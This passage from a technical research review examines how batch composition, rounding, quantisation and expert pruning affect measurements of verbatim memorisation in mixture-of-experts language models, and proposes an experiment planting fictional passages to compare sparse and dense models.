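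Even without a limit, the rest of the batch can affect the result through rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order may depend on the size of the batch. In a sparse model, this can also change which experts run. If the scores for the last place are 1.0000 and 0.9999, a tiny error can swap the two experts. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes such differences between runs and between machines, and avoids them with whole-number arithmetic, which it tests on OLMoE.

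Near-ties are more common when experts are smaller and more numerous. Xin counted a choice as a near-tie if the gap was less than 1% of the spread in that token's scores. With total and active parameters held fixed, near-ties made up 2.7% of choices with eight experts and 23.3% with 64. These figures come from the first 32 training steps, so a finished model could have fewer.

Weak evidence suggests that sparse models are more sensitive to the batch than dense ones. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave models one fixed prompt in five batch settings, used greedy decoding, and repeated the test five times. Two dense Qwen3 models produced one and two different completions. A sparse Qwen3 model produced two, and gpt-oss-20b, also sparse, averaged 3.8. The models differed in size and family, and Verma did not record their expert choices. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral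 Divergence* (2026) observed routes diverging after small numerical differences, but it included no experiment that held the routes fixed, so it could not establish that the diverging routes were the only cause.

The output of dense models can also depend on the software that runs them. Verma found that switching the software that computes attention changed the greedy output of three dense models on 39% to 55% of mathematics prompts. Rerunning one of these models with the same software changed the output on fewer than 1%. Any comparison of sparse and dense models should therefore use the same software and precision for both.

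Small changes matter most for passages close to a threshold. If a different batch lowered the probability of every correct token by 2%, a 50-token suffix would become about 64% less probable. That could push a passage below the 0.1% threshold, but it would hardly matter for one that is billions of times more probable than any control. Greedy tests are more sensitive to small changes, because one changed token breaks an exact match.

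A tester can allow for batch effects by scoring each passage in several batches and averaging the probabilities. If each attempt lands in an independent batch, this average can replace the fixed probability in the formula of Hayes and colleagues. No published study appears to have measured how much a sparse model's probability for memorised text varies between batches.

### Compressing models and removing experts

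People often run models in a quantised form, which stores each weight in fewer bits. This can change which experts a sparse model selects. In one of Verma's tests, quantisation changed 31.0% of the top expert choices.

The best measurements of what quantisation does to memorised text come from dense models. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) tested whether quantised copies of three Pythia models could still complete sequences the models were known to have memorised. With eight-bit weights, the models kept at least 97% of their original completions. With one common four-bit format, the one-billion-parameter model kept 72%, while its perplexity on ordinary text rose by only about 4%. The four-bit format therefore reduced recall of memorised text more than general ability, but the model could still complete most of the sequences.

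Sasi concludes that larger models keep a larger share of their memorised sequences after quantisation. The evidence for this is weak, because the shares did not rise steadily with model size. They were 39%, 27% and 72% in order of size. Even before quantisation, the models completed only 76% to 83% of the sequences they had supposedly memorised, perhaps because the software differed from that used in the original test. A tester should rerun the uncompressed model before attributing any loss to compression.

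Removing parts of a dense model can also reduce copying. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads suppresses verbatim memorisation in Pythia and GPT-2. This does not mean that the heads store the text, because attention may mainly help the model retrieve what the feed-forward layers store. Huang and colleagues froze a small model's attention heads and trained only its feed-forward layers, the part that experts replace. When a planted passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model still memorised 40 tokens of it on average, about 80% as many as when all its weights were trainable.

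No published study appears to have measured what removing experts from a sparse model does to its memorised text. Existing studies measure benchmark scores or errors in the layers' outputs. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for individual units inside experts that matter to only one kind of text, such as medicine or code. In OLMoE, about 17% of experts held 72% of a typical subject's units, and the rest of the units were scattered among the remaining experts. Removing a few experts would therefore not cleanly remove a subject, let alone one passage.

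Zhou and colleagues also removed a quarter of these units from six models, which kept 91% to 98% of their average performance. Sasi's results suggest that memorised text may not survive as well. Pruning methods often keep the parts that matter most on a sample of ordinary text, so they might remove an expert that helps with a rare memorised passage.

Removing an expert also disturbs the rest of the model. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) explains that tokens that would have used the expert go elsewhere, which can shift load to the remaining experts. In *Shared Low-rank Basis Factorization for Data-free Mixture-of-Experts Compression*, Cao, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculated how well one expert can replace another. Even with ideal routing, the substitute cannot supply any part of the missing output that points in a different direction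 from its own. In Mixtral and a Qwen3 model, this unavoidable error was 1,000 to 10,000 times larger in late layers than in early ones. This disruption is another reason why a model could stop reproducing a passage that the removed expert did not store.

### Separate controls for every model

Cooper and colleagues' threshold, which they set from matched controls, applies to only one model, because models differ in how well they predict unseen text. Among Jha and colleagues' models with 80 million active parameters, the 64-expert model's loss on unseen web text was 0.31 lower per token than the dense model's after one pass over the data. Over 50 tokens, this difference makes an unseen passage about five million times (e^(0.31 × 50)) more probable under the sparse model. Applying the dense model's threshold to the sparse model could therefore label many ordinary passages as memorised.

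With 32 repetitions, the error would be in the opposite direction. The sparse model's loss on unseen text was 0.76 higher per token than the dense model's, which makes an unseen 50-token passage about 3 × 10¹⁶ times less probable under the sparse model. The dense model's threshold would therefore be too strict for the sparse model and could miss text the sparse model had memorised. Quantised and pruned copies need their own controls for the same reason.

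The tester should also mix the controls and candidate passages in the same batches. Similar texts tend to use the same experts, so under a capacity limit, a batch of only candidates could have more expert assignments dropped than a varied one. The two groups' results would then differ for a reason unrelated to training.

### A decisive experiment

Researchers who control the training data can plant new passages and decide how often each one appears. Invented documents suit this well. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models completed almost none of the fictional documents before training on them, and almost none of the held-out ones at any stage. A decisive experiment could then go as follows:

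1. Write 6,000 fictional passages of about 200 tokens and randomly assign 1,000 each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The passages with no copies are the matched controls.
2. Scatter the copies through ordinary text and fix the order of all the training data.
3. Train a sparse model, a dense model with the same active parameters and a dense model with the same total parameters on this data. Add one or two dense sizes in between to give a curve.
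4. Repeat each run with several random seeds.
5. Compute the generation probability of each passage in several batches, and set a separate threshold for each model from its own controls.
6. For each number of copies, report the share of passages above the threshold at a stated false-positive rate, and the share that a user could extract within a fixed number of attempts.

The planted text would come to about 68 million tokens, or 0.07% of a 100-billion-token training run. Earlier studies have planted text on this scale in dense models. *Train Once, Answer All* combined many such insertions and removals in a single pretraining run of OLMo 2 1B. The larger dense model would need the most compute, about five times as much as the sparse one at OLMoE's size. Starting with Jha and colleagues' 64-expert model, which has 80 million active and 244 million total parameters, would take much less compute,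 though its results might not hold for larger models.

The repeated runs matter more for sparse models. Xin trained models with the same seed and data order but divided the work differently among processors. The sparse models' predictions were 80% as different as those of models trained from different seeds. For dense models, the figure was 12% with 32-bit arithmetic and 58% with 16-bit. The models had at most 117 million parameters and Xin did not test memorisation, but a single sparse model might memorise more or fewer of the planted passages by chance. Changing the data order made the sparse models differ more than changing the seed did, which is a good reason to hold the order constant.

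Saved checkpoints would allow all four comparisons from the same runs. For equal compute at OLMoE's size, researchers could compare the finished sparse model with the larger dense model 19% of the way through its training. For equal loss, they could choose checkpoints that predict unseen text equally well. Because the data order is fixed, they could count how many copies of a passage each checkpoint had been trained on. For a fair comparison, each intermediate checkpoint would need its own short final phase of training at a falling learning rate.

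Reporting both shares would separate memorisation from extraction. A sparse model might memorise as many passages as the larger dense model, while a user could extract only as many from it as from the smaller one. None of the studies in the table could have detected that. Researchers could then quantise the same models or remove experts from them, and measure the effect on passages for which they know the exact number of copies.
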